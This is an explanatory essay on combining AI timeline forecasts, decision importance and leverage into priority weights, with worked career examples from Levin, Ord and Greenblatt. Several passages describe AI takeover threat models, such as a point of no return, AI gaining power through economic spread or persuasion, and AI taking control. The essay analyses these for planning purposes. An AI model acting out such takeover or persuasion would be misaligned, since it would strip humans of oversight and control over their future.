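# Combining AI timelines, decision importance and leverage into one priority weight

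## What the weight is made of

People who want to influence how advanced AI turns out have to choose between work that produces results within a year or two and work that needs ten, without anyone knowing whether ten years remain. One way to decide which dates to plan for is to give each date a priority weight, a single number that combines how likely advanced AI is to arrive then, how important the decisions made then will be, and how much the planner can influence them.

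Current forecasts differ widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects, among other things, that the new evidence is about automating AI research, and that sceptics dispute the step from there to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that an expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 had a median of 2050.

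Some of that spread arises because the forecasts are for different levels of AI. Ord's forecast is for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The panel's forecast was for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost.

### Three factors

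A timeline distribution assigns a probability to each date when AI might reach a given level. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published one for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord splits it by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Such forecasts change quickly. According to Tadepalli, by November Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance of AI reaching the same level by the end of 2027, over a year before the current term ends.

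The decision importance of a period is the share of the difference between a good and a bad AI outcome that depends on decisions made in that period. If a government will decide in 2029 whether companies may train systems above a certain size, and a tenth of that difference depends on its choice, then 2029 has an importance of at least 10%. The LessWrong essay *What's going on with crunch time* describes the future of AI as a set of decisions scattered over time in an unknown pattern, which may have one dense stretch ("crunch time"), several, or none.

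Importance can peak before or after the day AI arrives. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to watch is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. The takeover could still be years away, but it would be too late to prevent it. Importance can peak after arrival if humans keep control and then have to decide what to do with the technology.

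The shares add up to 100% by convention. If a good outcome needs one decision to go right in 2028 and another in 2034, getting either wrong loses that outcome, so there is a case for giving each year a 100% share. Splitting the credit 50/50 is one way to divide it, and another way would give different weights.

Leverage is how much one extra unit of a given actor's work changes the outcome in a given scenario or period. An aide to the minister drafting that 2029 law can shift it with a month's effort, while a first-year student mostly can't. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) gives the extreme case of a farmer in the Central African Republic who, even if the present is the most influential time in history, has no access to the opportunities that make it so. MacAskill also imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have set the course of the human future but had no means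 of knowing it. That moment was "pivotal" without being influential. Its importance was enormous but the hunter-gatherer's leverage was close to nil, which is a good reason to estimate the two separately.

Authors define leverage differently, and the differences matter when leverage is multiplied by other factors. Will MacAskill's "influentialness" is the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources at a given time, which already includes the stakes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, 2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy in a given timeline scenario, which also includes the value of the future that the work protects. Multiplying either figure by importance would count the stakes twice. In a product of three factors, leverage has to be the fraction by which one unit of work shifts whatever the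 period's decisions settle. If the decisions of 2029 settle 10% of the outcome and a year of work shifts them by a thousandth, the work is worth 0.01% of everything at stake.

Growth causes a similar problem. MacAskill's measure covers only direct spending. It excludes investment, which for him includes both money in the market and time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds the line between the two unclear. For example, it is unclear whether money spent on recruiting altruists is also investment, or whether a lasting change in a society's values is. A planner doesn't need a general answer but does need to count each gain in only one place. Taylor and MacAskill count the growth of money, people and knowledge as part of leverage on longer timelines. Someone deciding whether to study first can't count the skill from the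 degree as leverage, because it is already a benefit of the option to study.

### The formula

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, set the value of a little extra work on a problem equal to the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, says that anyone choosing a strategy should likewise consider both how likely each timeline is and how much impact they can have in it, and that likelihood has received far more attention. Trevor Levin, in *Timelines to what?* (2026), adds decision importance and calls the result the DIAL distribution (decision importance, adjusted for leverage).

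Write *s* for a scenario, meaning a possible arrival date or range of dates, and *t* for a period in which people take decisions. The weight of period *t* is then

w(t) = [ Σₛ P(s) × I(t | s) × L(t | s) ] ÷ [ Σᵤ Σₛ P(s) × I(u | s) × L(u | s) ]

P(s) is the probability of the scenario, I(t | s) is the importance of period *t* if that scenario comes true, and L(t | s) is the planner's leverage in that period and scenario. The sum in the denominator runs over every period *u*, so that the weights add up to 1. A common factor in the leverage figures cancels, so only their ratios matter. The probabilities are the planner's own. Two people will get different weights if they differ in either their forecasts or their jobs.

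An invented example shows the arithmetic. AI arrives in 2029 with probability 0.3 or in 2035 with probability 0.7. The example covers two periods, 2027–2032 and 2033–2038. If AI arrives early, 80% of the importance falls in the first period and 20% in the second; if it arrives late, the shares are reversed. Leverage is 3 in the first period of the early scenario, because few others will have had time to start on the problem, and 1 in every other case.

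| | Decisions of 2027–2032 | Decisions of 2033–2038 | Scenario total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in 2029 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.72 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.06 | 0.78 |
| AI arrives in 2035 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Period total | 0.86 | 0.62 | 1.48 |

The first period gets 0.86 ÷ 1.48, or 58% of the weight, and the second gets 42%. The first period leads only because of the leverage multiplier in one cell. Without leverage (every L equal to 1), the totals would be 0.38 for the first period and 0.62 for the second.

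### Two readings of the index

People mix up the totals in the table's right-hand column and bottom row. The right-hand column groups the priority weight by when AI arrives, with 53% on the scenario where it arrives in 2029. The bottom row groups the same weight by when people make decisions, with 58% on decisions made in 2027–2032, whenever AI arrives. Both sets of totals come from the same four cells.

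The two readings suit different choices. A researcher deciding whether to prepare for AI in 2029 or in 2035 needs the arrival reading. Taylor and MacAskill's comparison uses this reading and keeps the probability of each scenario separate, so the reader has to multiply it in. Someone deciding whether to spend the next two years working or studying needs the calendar reading, because studying would take them away from work during those particular years. Ord argues for the calendar reading in a remark that Kokotajlo quotes, about focusing on "the time of action" and less on when the event itself happens.

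The usual mistake is to multiply by the arrival probabilities twice. In the invented case, the importance of 2027–2032 as a calendar period is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, which already includes the arrival probabilities. A planner who multiplies 38% and 62% by 0.3 and 0.7 again, then rescales them to sum to 100%, gets 21% and 79%, which nearly halves the first period's share. This mistake is most likely when someone supplies importance by calendar period as a finished estimate, because the planner can't see the scenarios behind it.

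A leverage multiplier meant for one reading can also be misapplied to the other. Levin starts from importance by calendar period, but describes the highest leverage multiplier as one for "pre-2029 worlds", which most naturally means worlds where AI arrives before 2029. Some decisions made before 2029 belong to worlds where AI arrives much later, and the multiplier was not meant for those. In the invented case, tripling everything in the first period would give it 65% of the weight. The correct figure is 58%, because the period's average leverage across both scenarios is about 2.3. This error always overstates the early period's weight when early-arrival worlds have the higher leverage.

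### From a weight to a choice

Options can be compared by a score, which is the sum of each period's weight multiplied by what the option achieves in that period. Someone who starts work now and delivers one unit in each period scores 0.58 + 0.42 = 1. Someone who trains through the first period, delivering nothing, and then delivers two units in the second scores 2 × 0.42 = 0.84, so starting now is better. With the weights from importance alone, 38% and 62%, training would have scored 1.24 and been the better option.

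The break-even multiplier is how many times as effective a slow option must be, once it pays off, to equal one that works at once. If the quick option delivers at a steady rate throughout and the slow one misses a share *m* of the total weight, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − m). Here, a trained person who misses the whole first period misses 58% of the weight, so they must be about 2.4 times as effective afterwards. If they miss only half of that period, and the weight is spread evenly within it, the multiplier falls to about 1.4.

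The same calculation works for rough guesses. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord allows that the chance of AI getting there first might reduce the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even half. To break even, the project would need 1.25 or 2 times the impact of the alternative. Ord argues that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact easily clears either threshold. For most people, it is probably harder to estimate whether a given project has such a large multiple than to estimate the reduction for AI.

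All of this holds for small additions of work. MacAskill, following the economist Philip Trammell's work on the timing of philanthropy, treats the good done at a given time as depending partly on how much money is spent then and how quickly returns diminish. One person's career hardly changes either, but a funder with a large share of a field's money does, and lowers the leverage of whichever period gets most of that money.

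### Why a median is not enough

A plan's expected value is the probability of each possible AI arrival date times what the plan would achieve if AI arrived then, summed over all dates. Calculating it requires the whole probability distribution, but a median gives only the date by which AI has a 50% chance of having arrived.

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast had its median in 2030. A planner who uses only that median would drop a project that pays off in January 2033 and is worthless if AI arrives before then, because the payoff would come at least two years too late. Leaving importance and leverage aside, the full distribution preserves 37% of the project's value, the sum of the 13% and 24% that the forecast placed after the next presidential term. The project is therefore still the better choice if its impact would be three times that of an immediate alternative. Relying on the median can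 also make a project seem safer than it is. Work due in January 2029 would be finished before the median date, but the same forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would arrive first.

The peak of the curve, 2028, would have been an even worse guide, because Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, as Ord notes. In the Wiblin interview, Ord compares the situation to a town under a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan for the first case and earthworks to divert the lava for the second. Using the mean instead of the median doesn't help either. Calculating a plan's value at the mean arrival date gives the right answer when that value changes linearly with the date, but a project with a completion date is worth nothing if AI arrives before it is finished and its full value if AI arrives later.

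## A master's degree: Levin's calculation

Trevor Levin, who helps the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) spend its money on AI governance, applied the DIAL distribution to a career choice in June 2026. He compared taking an entry-level AI policy job in January 2027 with first spending January 2027 to December 2028 on a master's in public policy. *Timelines to what?* assumes that the degree makes each later year of work 40% more effective through 2036, after which the rest of the person's résumé will matter more. It also assumes that, apart from the degree's effect, a year of work is equally effective whenever it happens.

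Levin compares the two options four times, each time with a better account of what the timeline should measure. The first comparison is a tie, the second narrowly favors the degree, the third favors it more clearly, and the fourth goes against it.

### A deadline, then a forecast

The simplest version treats the median arrival date of transformative AI as a deadline. If that date is the end of 2033, starting work now gives seven years of work. Studying first gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is also worth seven. The two options are therefore equal, and the degree would be better only with a later deadline.

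So the answer depends on which level of AI sets the deadline. On AI capabilities, Levin mostly defers to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who has different medians for different levels. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, his median is early 2031 for the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median is late 2034 for the same test applied to everything needed to build AI and win wars, including mining and manufacturing. If the deadline is the start of 2031, the job comes out ahead, with 4 years to the degree's 2.8. If it is the end of 2034, the degree comes out slightly ahead, with 8.4 years to the job's 8.

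Levin's next version replaces the deadline with a probability distribution over when AI will arrive, divided into four-year periods that roughly match US presidential terms. Work loses its value if AI has already arrived, so each year counts in proportion to the chance that it hasn't. In this version, the degree "barely wins".

An invented forecast with the same median shows how small the margin can be. It puts the chance of arrival at 20% in 2027–2028, 26% in 2029–2032, 16% in 2033–2036 and 38% later, spread evenly within each period. The chance that AI has not yet arrived then averages 90% in the first period, 67% in the second and 46% in the third. Someone who starts work now can expect 2 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.67 + 4 × 0.46 = 6.32 useful years by the end of 2036. The graduate can expect only the last two terms, 4.52 years, but is 1.4 times as effective, which makes them equivalent to 6.33 years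 without the degree.

The result is clearer under other forecasts. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which Forethought's *Broad Timelines* splits by presidential term, the break-even multiplier is about 1.5, so a 40% boost is too small to justify the degree. Under Ord's own forecast, which is for a different level of AI, the multiplier is about 1.3, so the same boost is comfortably large enough.

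### Decisions before and after the milestone

A capability forecast still assumes that useful work ends when AI arrives. Levin had objected to this before, replying as tlevin on the Effective Altruism Forum to *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US. *Enough about AI timelines* complained that people almost never measure timelines by the opportunities to act, and that some drop projects that would peak in 2029 to look for faster and worse ones. Levin agreed that people plan too much around a median, and defined timelines as the distribution of the most important decisions about building transformative AI. One reason Levin gave for wanting to know that distribution was to judge whether graduate school is worth being "out of the action".

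In the 2026 proposal, Levin expects important decisions both before and after any capability milestone. Some have probably been made already. Others will come shortly before or after someone builds an AI that could cause human extinction, either by taking control itself or by making new weapons possible. If humanity survives that period, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, protect and expand civilisation, and Levin counts those decisions among the most important.

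Kokotajlo's 2020 essay on the point of no return, which can come well before AI takes control, also describes two slower ways of losing influence. In one, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. In the other, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it makes politics so tribal that governments and AI developers can no longer be convinced to take the risk seriously.

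The persuasion case is mostly a loss of leverage, because governments still make decisions that matter but the people worried about AI can no longer sway them. If nobody can stop a badly designed system that is about to be built, importance falls too, because no remaining decision would change much. Kokotajlo allows that influence may fade over several years and that the fading may have begun long ago. Unlike a single date, shares of importance and leverage by period can represent this gradual loss.

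The window between two milestones can also be shorter than the gap between their medians. Greenblatt's median for AI that outperforms top human experts is about 3.5 years after the median for the AI-research milestone. But if the research milestone comes before 2035, Greenblatt's median for the wait between them is only about 1.75 years, half the time to act that a student would expect from subtracting one median from the other. The gap between the medians is larger because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up, which pushes the later milestone's median further out.

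For the third version of the comparison, *Timelines to what?* uses shares of decision importance that Greenblatt endorsed: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Someone who starts work now is present for the first three periods, which hold 60% of the importance. The graduate misses the first period and is present for 45%, which a 40% boost raises to 1.4 × 45% = 63%. The years after 2036 don't affect the comparison, because by then the degree makes no difference. The break-even multiplier is 0.60 ÷ 0.45 = 1.33, so a 40% boost is enough.

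Greenblatt's capability forecast would have given the opposite answer to Greenblatt's importance figures. Levin summarises the forecast as a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. In the second version of the comparison, this gives a break-even multiplier of about 1.39 even if AI has no chance of arriving between March 2031 and the end of 2036. If the cumulative chance instead reaches 70% by the end of 2036, the multiplier is about 1.45 and the degree is the worse option.

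### Leverage reverses the answer

Levin then multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage: 3 before 2029, 1 in both periods from 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 after 2036. The case for a high early figure is that if AI comes soon, fewer people will be working on the problem and it will be easier to see what to aim at.

| Period | Importance | Leverage | Product | DIAL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
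| 2029–2032 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 0.40 | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The years before 2029 now carry as much total weight as the eight years from 2029 to 2036. Someone who starts work immediately collects 87% of the total weight by the end of 2036. The graduate, who starts in 2029, collects 1.4 × 43.5% = 61%. To break even, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness, but it adds only 40%.

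A much smaller early multiplier would also reverse the answer. The degree gains 40% of the product for 2029–2036, which is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. It loses the whole product for the years before 2029, which is 0.15 times the early multiplier. The gain and loss are equal when the early multiplier is 1.2, so the degree is the better choice below that value. The multiplier of 1/3 for the years after 2036 changes the percentages in the table but doesn't affect the choice.

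| Version | Start work now | Degree first | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at the end of 2033 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.40 |
| Capability forecast (invented figures) | 6.32 years | 6.33 years | 1.40 |
| Decision importance | 60% | 63% | 1.33 |
| Importance and leverage | 87% | 61% | 2.00 |

A person can agree with Levin's final answer without believing in a threefold multiplier. Someone who thinks early work has 1.5 times the leverage of later work gets a break-even multiplier of 1.5 and should also skip the degree. The answer could change only for someone who sees little or no early advantage, or who thinks later work has more leverage.

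### Where the figures come from

The importance shares are one person's rough judgement. They come from a recent conversation in which Greenblatt endorsed "something like" those numbers. The degree's margin in the third version is only three percentage points. If the share before 2029 were 18% and the shares for 2029–2036 stayed the same, importance alone would give a tie.

Greenblatt's views on related questions have moved by more than that. Redwood Research published the forecast with a warning that the probabilities were "pretty reflectively unstable". Greenblatt had recently raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, then moved back somewhat towards later dates after another week of thought. Importance shares need not change in proportion to a capability forecast, but they would very likely change if the forecast doubled.

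The leverage multipliers have a weaker basis. Levin adapted them from the median answers to "a slightly different question" in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff. Levin calls the adaptation crude and the numbers quite possibly "totally wrong", but finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. A ratio of 3 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction without changing the answer, since 1.5 and 6 are both above 1.2.

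Levin calls the example dramatically oversimplified and does not conclude that nobody should take a master's degree, though Levin is on a four-year leave from one and probably won't go back. Levin also suspects that the AI safety field's current split of effort between short and longer timelines may not be far from the one these weights imply, and the post does not claim that the field puts too little effort into short timelines.

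A footnote also distinguishes the degree from other slow investments. A policy degree remains useful in many futures, so it loses value mainly because more people will be working on AI by then. Research aimed at a late AI arrival has a further problem, because the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like many years ahead. The degree calculation therefore can't simply be reused for a long research project, even one that also takes two years and is expected to yield the same 40%.

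### Testing three assumptions

**The calculation assumes that the degree stops mattering after 2036.** If the 40% advantage instead lasts for as long as there are decisions to influence, the graduate misses only 15% of the total importance, and the break-even multiplier on importance alone falls from 1.33 to 1.18. With leverage included, it falls from 2.0 to 1.77, still well above the graduate's 1.4. The gain is limited because Levin assigns a low leverage multiplier to the years after 2036. For the degree to be the better choice, the early leverage multiplier would now have to fall below about 1.56.

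A shorter benefit weakens the case for the degree more. If the advantage ends after 2032, the degree gains 0.4 × 25% = 10% of the importance and loses 15%, so it fails even before leverage is counted. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the advantage must last until mid-2035 for the degree to break even on importance alone. Levin's cutoff is only a year and a half later, so the "yes" in the third version depends quite heavily on that cutoff.

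Levin's calculation assumes that the student misses everything before 2029, so it counts the whole 15% as lost. But the proposal appeared in June 2026 and the course starts in January 2027, so the person is free for the second half of 2026 under both options. If the importance is spread evenly from June 2026 to December 2028, the two years of study cover 24 of the 31 months, or 77% of the importance. The break-even multiplier with leverage is then 1.77. A student who also works full-time through a three-month summer misses 68% and needs a multiplier of 1.68.

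With these figures, the degree is the better choice if the early leverage multiplier, times the share of the early period that the student misses, is less than 1.2. At a multiplier of 3, that means missing less than 40% of the period. Part-time study alongside a policy job might stay under that limit, if it brought the same 40% advantage. Full-time study almost certainly wouldn't. Importance may also rise towards the end of 2028 as AI systems improve, in which case the student misses more than an even spread suggests.

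**Levin's threefold leverage is meant for worlds where AI arrives early, but the calculation applies it to everything done before 2029.** A reporting rule for AI companies that an aide helps write in 2027 may still be in force if AI arrives in 2035. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* makes a similar point about research aimed at an early arrival, which builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI comes later. Conversely, if AI arrives in 2028, many decisions about how to use it will come after 2028, and by Levin's reasoning those deserve the higher multiplier too.

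To apply the multipliers correctly, a planner has to split each period's importance by when AI arrives. Greenblatt's shares don't include that split, so the split below is invented. It gives AI a 25% chance of arriving before 2029 and keeps Greenblatt's totals for each period. If AI arrives that early, 40% of the importance falls before 2029, 40% in 2029–2036 and 20% later.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 |
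|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives before 2029 (leverage 3) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| AI arrives later (leverage 1) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total importance | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Importance × leverage | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The product for the years before 2029 falls from 0.45 to 0.35, because a third of their importance comes from worlds where AI arrives later. The product for 2029–2036 rises from 0.45 to 0.65. The break-even multiplier becomes 1 + 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54, so the degree is still the worse choice, but by much less than before. The table leaves out Levin's lower multiplier for worlds where AI arrives after 2036. Including it would raise the break-even multiplier slightly, since those worlds probably account for more of the importance in 2029–2036 than in earlier years.

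Levin's figure of 2.0 is right only in the extreme case where all the importance before 2029 belongs to early-arrival worlds and none of the importance in 2029–2036 does. With the other figures in the table unchanged, the degree would be the better choice if no more than 22% of the importance in early-arrival worlds came before 2029. Kokotajlo's account of an early point of no return implies a much higher share. But someone who expects the main decisions to be about what to do with advanced AI once it exists could reasonably put the share lower, and would then have a case for the degree even with a threefold multiplier.

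The corrections are also cumulative. If leverage is assigned by arrival date and the student misses only 77% of the early period, the break-even multiplier is 1.42, almost exactly the degree's own multiplier. Working through the summer lowers the break-even to 1.36. If the degree's advantage also continues after 2036, the break-even is about 1.3 without the summer job, even if leverage falls to a third after 2036 in every world except the early-arrival ones. Under this split, a careful version of Levin's own method therefore favours the degree by a small margin.

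But forecasts have shortened since June, which weakens the case for the degree. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and he was the member of the AI Futures Project who expected one soonest. In November Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027, after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revisions, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

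A student who accepts these forecasts should probably assign more importance to the years before 2029. If the share for those years rises from 15% to 20% and the shares for other periods shrink in proportion, the break-even multiplier based on importance alone is 1.47. The degree is then the worse choice even if early work has no extra leverage.

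## A book that takes five years: Ord's calculation and Greenblatt's reply

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord considers projects that take five years or more to pay off. His worked example is a book, and he finds that the chance of AI arriving first reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. In his reply, Ryan Greenblatt accepts the essay's apparent thesis but still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. The two disagree about how soon AI will come and how much more a person can achieve if it comes soon, and each disagreement increases the effect of the other.

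### The case for a wide forecast

Well-informed people still disagree about AI timelines, though nearly all of them have shortened theirs. Ord argues that anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to treat those who disagree as very unlikely to be right, even though an equally informed person who disagrees will see more clearly about half the time. Many of these people also draw on fields that no single person is well placed to judge.

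Each forecaster is also uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early, but his early-2026 forecast had an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

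Ord's own forecast, with its median of 2038, has the same lopsided shape. He gives a 10% chance of arrival by about 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after about 2126.

The argument from disagreement doesn't settle how much weight each forecaster should get. Equal weights make sense if nobody has a better record, but Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found clear differences over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Weighting people by that record would give a wide distribution with an earlier centre. But the record is short, and predicting 18 months of progress well doesn't show who is right about the last steps to transformative AI.

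Ord chose to forecast transformative AI because it is likely to badly disrupt plans that pay off after it arrives. The threshold is loose and also includes AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable. Several readers objected that this could happen years before or after AI becomes able to take over or doubles the pace of progress. Ord replied that a precise milestone wouldn't remove the difficulty, because someone who forecasts when 99% of remote jobs will be automated still has to work out how that date relates to the deadline for solving alignment.

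### Reading a forecast by presidential term

Ord's split of Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term shows the uncertainty that a single date leaves out. The next term is the most likely, at 35%, so a plan that suits only that term has a 65% chance of being made for the wrong one.

People would also face very different circumstances in each term. If AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as now. By 2035, Ord suggests, an investment bubble may have burst and destroyed some of today's leading AI companies, and China may have built a strong chip industry in response to 13 years of export controls. Unemployment might be in double digits, which would change what regulation is politically possible. People who warned about AI may have lost influence because so many years passed without the changes they described.

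Work tailored to today's companies and officials therefore has less leverage in late scenarios, which lowers its priority weight there. Ord would put less effort into such work and be less willing to compromise on values to please whoever is currently in charge. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear would not solve the problem, because Ord expects it to last until the events are very close, when only crude responses will be left.

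### What the book loses

Ord allows about five years for a book to have an effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication, and then wait another year or more for it to influence anyone. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had if AI were no concern. The break-even multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. After *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, Ord had assumed there was no time for another one, but now thinks he misjudged how strong the argument was.

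The calculation gives the book full credit even if AI arrives the day after the five years are up. A stricter version spreads the book's effect evenly over years five to ten and counts only the part that comes before AI. If the chance of arrival rises evenly from 20% at five years to 50% at twelve, the book keeps about 69% of its value. A quick project that has its effect over the first five years keeps about 90%. The break-even multiplier is then 0.90 ÷ 0.69 = 1.3, which is close to Ord's simpler figure.

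Longer projects lose more. On the same assumption, AI has a 41% chance of arriving within ten years, so a project that has no effect for its first ten years needs a multiplier of 1.7 to compensate.

Ord argues that long projects can clear such thresholds easily because some of them grow. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But Ord chose this example knowing it had succeeded. Someone founding an organisation today should use the average multiple across all similar attempts, including those that fail, and that average is much harder to estimate.

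Ord also concedes that the discount for AI arriving first isn't the only one. AI safety and governance will probably be less neglected later, so direct work on them now gets an extra multiplier, and in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. For the book, any multiplier above 1.25 matters more than that risk. If the field doubles in size over the five years, and the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the field's size, work now is worth twice as much as work in five years. The book then has to be 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 times as good as the quick alternative.

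Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the runner-up. With a threshold of 2.5, this guess is right only if the slow option is at least 2.5 times as good as the best quick one in about half of such cases. Ord has no data on this, and the answer surely varies between people. For a well-known author, writing a book may be much better than the next-best option, while a graduate choosing between two similar research posts probably doesn't have such a clear favourite.

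Ord concludes from this that people working on transformative AI are probably underrating projects that need five years or more. But he thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for AI arriving early. He suspects that AI safety professionals already hedge strongly against that possibility and may even be betting on it.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated in under 2.5 years and a 50% chance that it will be in under 5. The capability forecast that Levin used is based on these figures. Greenblatt accepts that the arguments for them aren't clear-cut and that there is no consensus, but he doesn't think deferring to other experts would lengthen his timelines much. It would make his distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later, while also raising the chance of very early automation. He usually states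 figures closer to his view before deferring, so that people who defer to one another don't count the same opinion repeatedly.

Most of the reply is about leverage, which Greenblatt thinks is higher in short timelines for reasons beyond neglectedness:

- Less will have changed by the time AI arrives, so it is easier to choose an approach that will fit. Ord's description of 2035 supports this point, though Ord uses it to argue for plans that don't depend on present conditions.
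- Short timelines are riskier, and Greenblatt thinks most kinds of work achieve more in riskier worlds. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth five percentage points if the risk is 50%, but only one if it is 10%. Greenblatt notes that this reason depends on his views about the level of risk and about which work is most useful.
- People think more concretely about the near future, which Greenblatt expects to make them less prone to bias.

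Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes later. If an AI company improves its security in case AI arrives in 2028, the improvements still protect it in 2034. Work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones, because a research field that needs eight years to mature can't help much if AI arrives in two.

The weaker part of this claim is that focusing on short timelines generally does little harm if AI comes later. One reader objected that Anthropic and others have used the prospect of early AI to justify joining the race at the frontier, which pushes the frontier forward. Ord also points out that people who warn loudly about a particular year may see their position discredited if that year passes quietly, which would leave them with less influence in the 2030s.

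The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously concerns "better futures" work, which aims to make the future go better if humanity survives rather than to make survival more likely. If a large share of effort should go to this work, and if it has more leverage when AI comes late, the case for focusing on short timelines weakens. Greenblatt doesn't currently agree with either premise but is very uncertain about both.

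### Where the two calculations part

On Greenblatt's forecast, a book that takes five years has a 50% chance of arriving too late and a break-even multiplier of 2, compared with 1.25 on Ord's forecast. But Greenblatt is forecasting the automation of AI research, which would probably come before the transformative AI that Ord is forecasting. Greenblatt's median wait between the research milestone and AI that outperforms top human experts is 1.75 years. Delaying the whole forecast by that much lowers the chance that the book arrives too late to roughly 32.5% and the multiplier to about 1.5.

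Which event to use depends on the book. A book meant to persuade governments to regulate AI research may be useless once that research is automated and progress is too fast for legislation, so the 50% figure is the right one for that book. Even Ord's threshold may be too early a deadline for a book about sharing the benefits of AI.

Greenblatt's points about leverage and transfer can go into the same calculation. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before the slow project pays off. Quick work is worth *L* if AI arrives that early and *T* if it arrives later, on a scale where ordinary work in a late scenario is worth 1. The quick option's expected value is then pL + (1 − p)T. A slow option that is *k* times as effective is worth (1 − p)k, so the two are equal when

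k = T + pL ÷ (1 − p)

When *L* and *T* both equal 1, this reduces to the simple break-even multiplier. The table also includes a leverage of 3, which Levin used for early scenarios, and a case where quick work keeps only half its value if AI comes late.

| Chance of AI within five years | L = 1, T = 1 | L = 3, T = 1 | L = 1, T = 0.5 | L = 3, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
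| Greenblatt, shifted by 1.75 years, 32.5% | 1.48 | 2.44 | 0.98 | 1.94 |
| Greenblatt, as stated, 50% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 |

Replacing Ord's forecast with Greenblatt's raises the threshold by 0.75 with equal leverage and by 2.25 with threefold leverage. A book that would do three times as much good as the quick alternative is therefore clearly the better choice under Ord's forecast, even with threefold leverage, but under Greenblatt's it is the better choice only if leverage is below 2.

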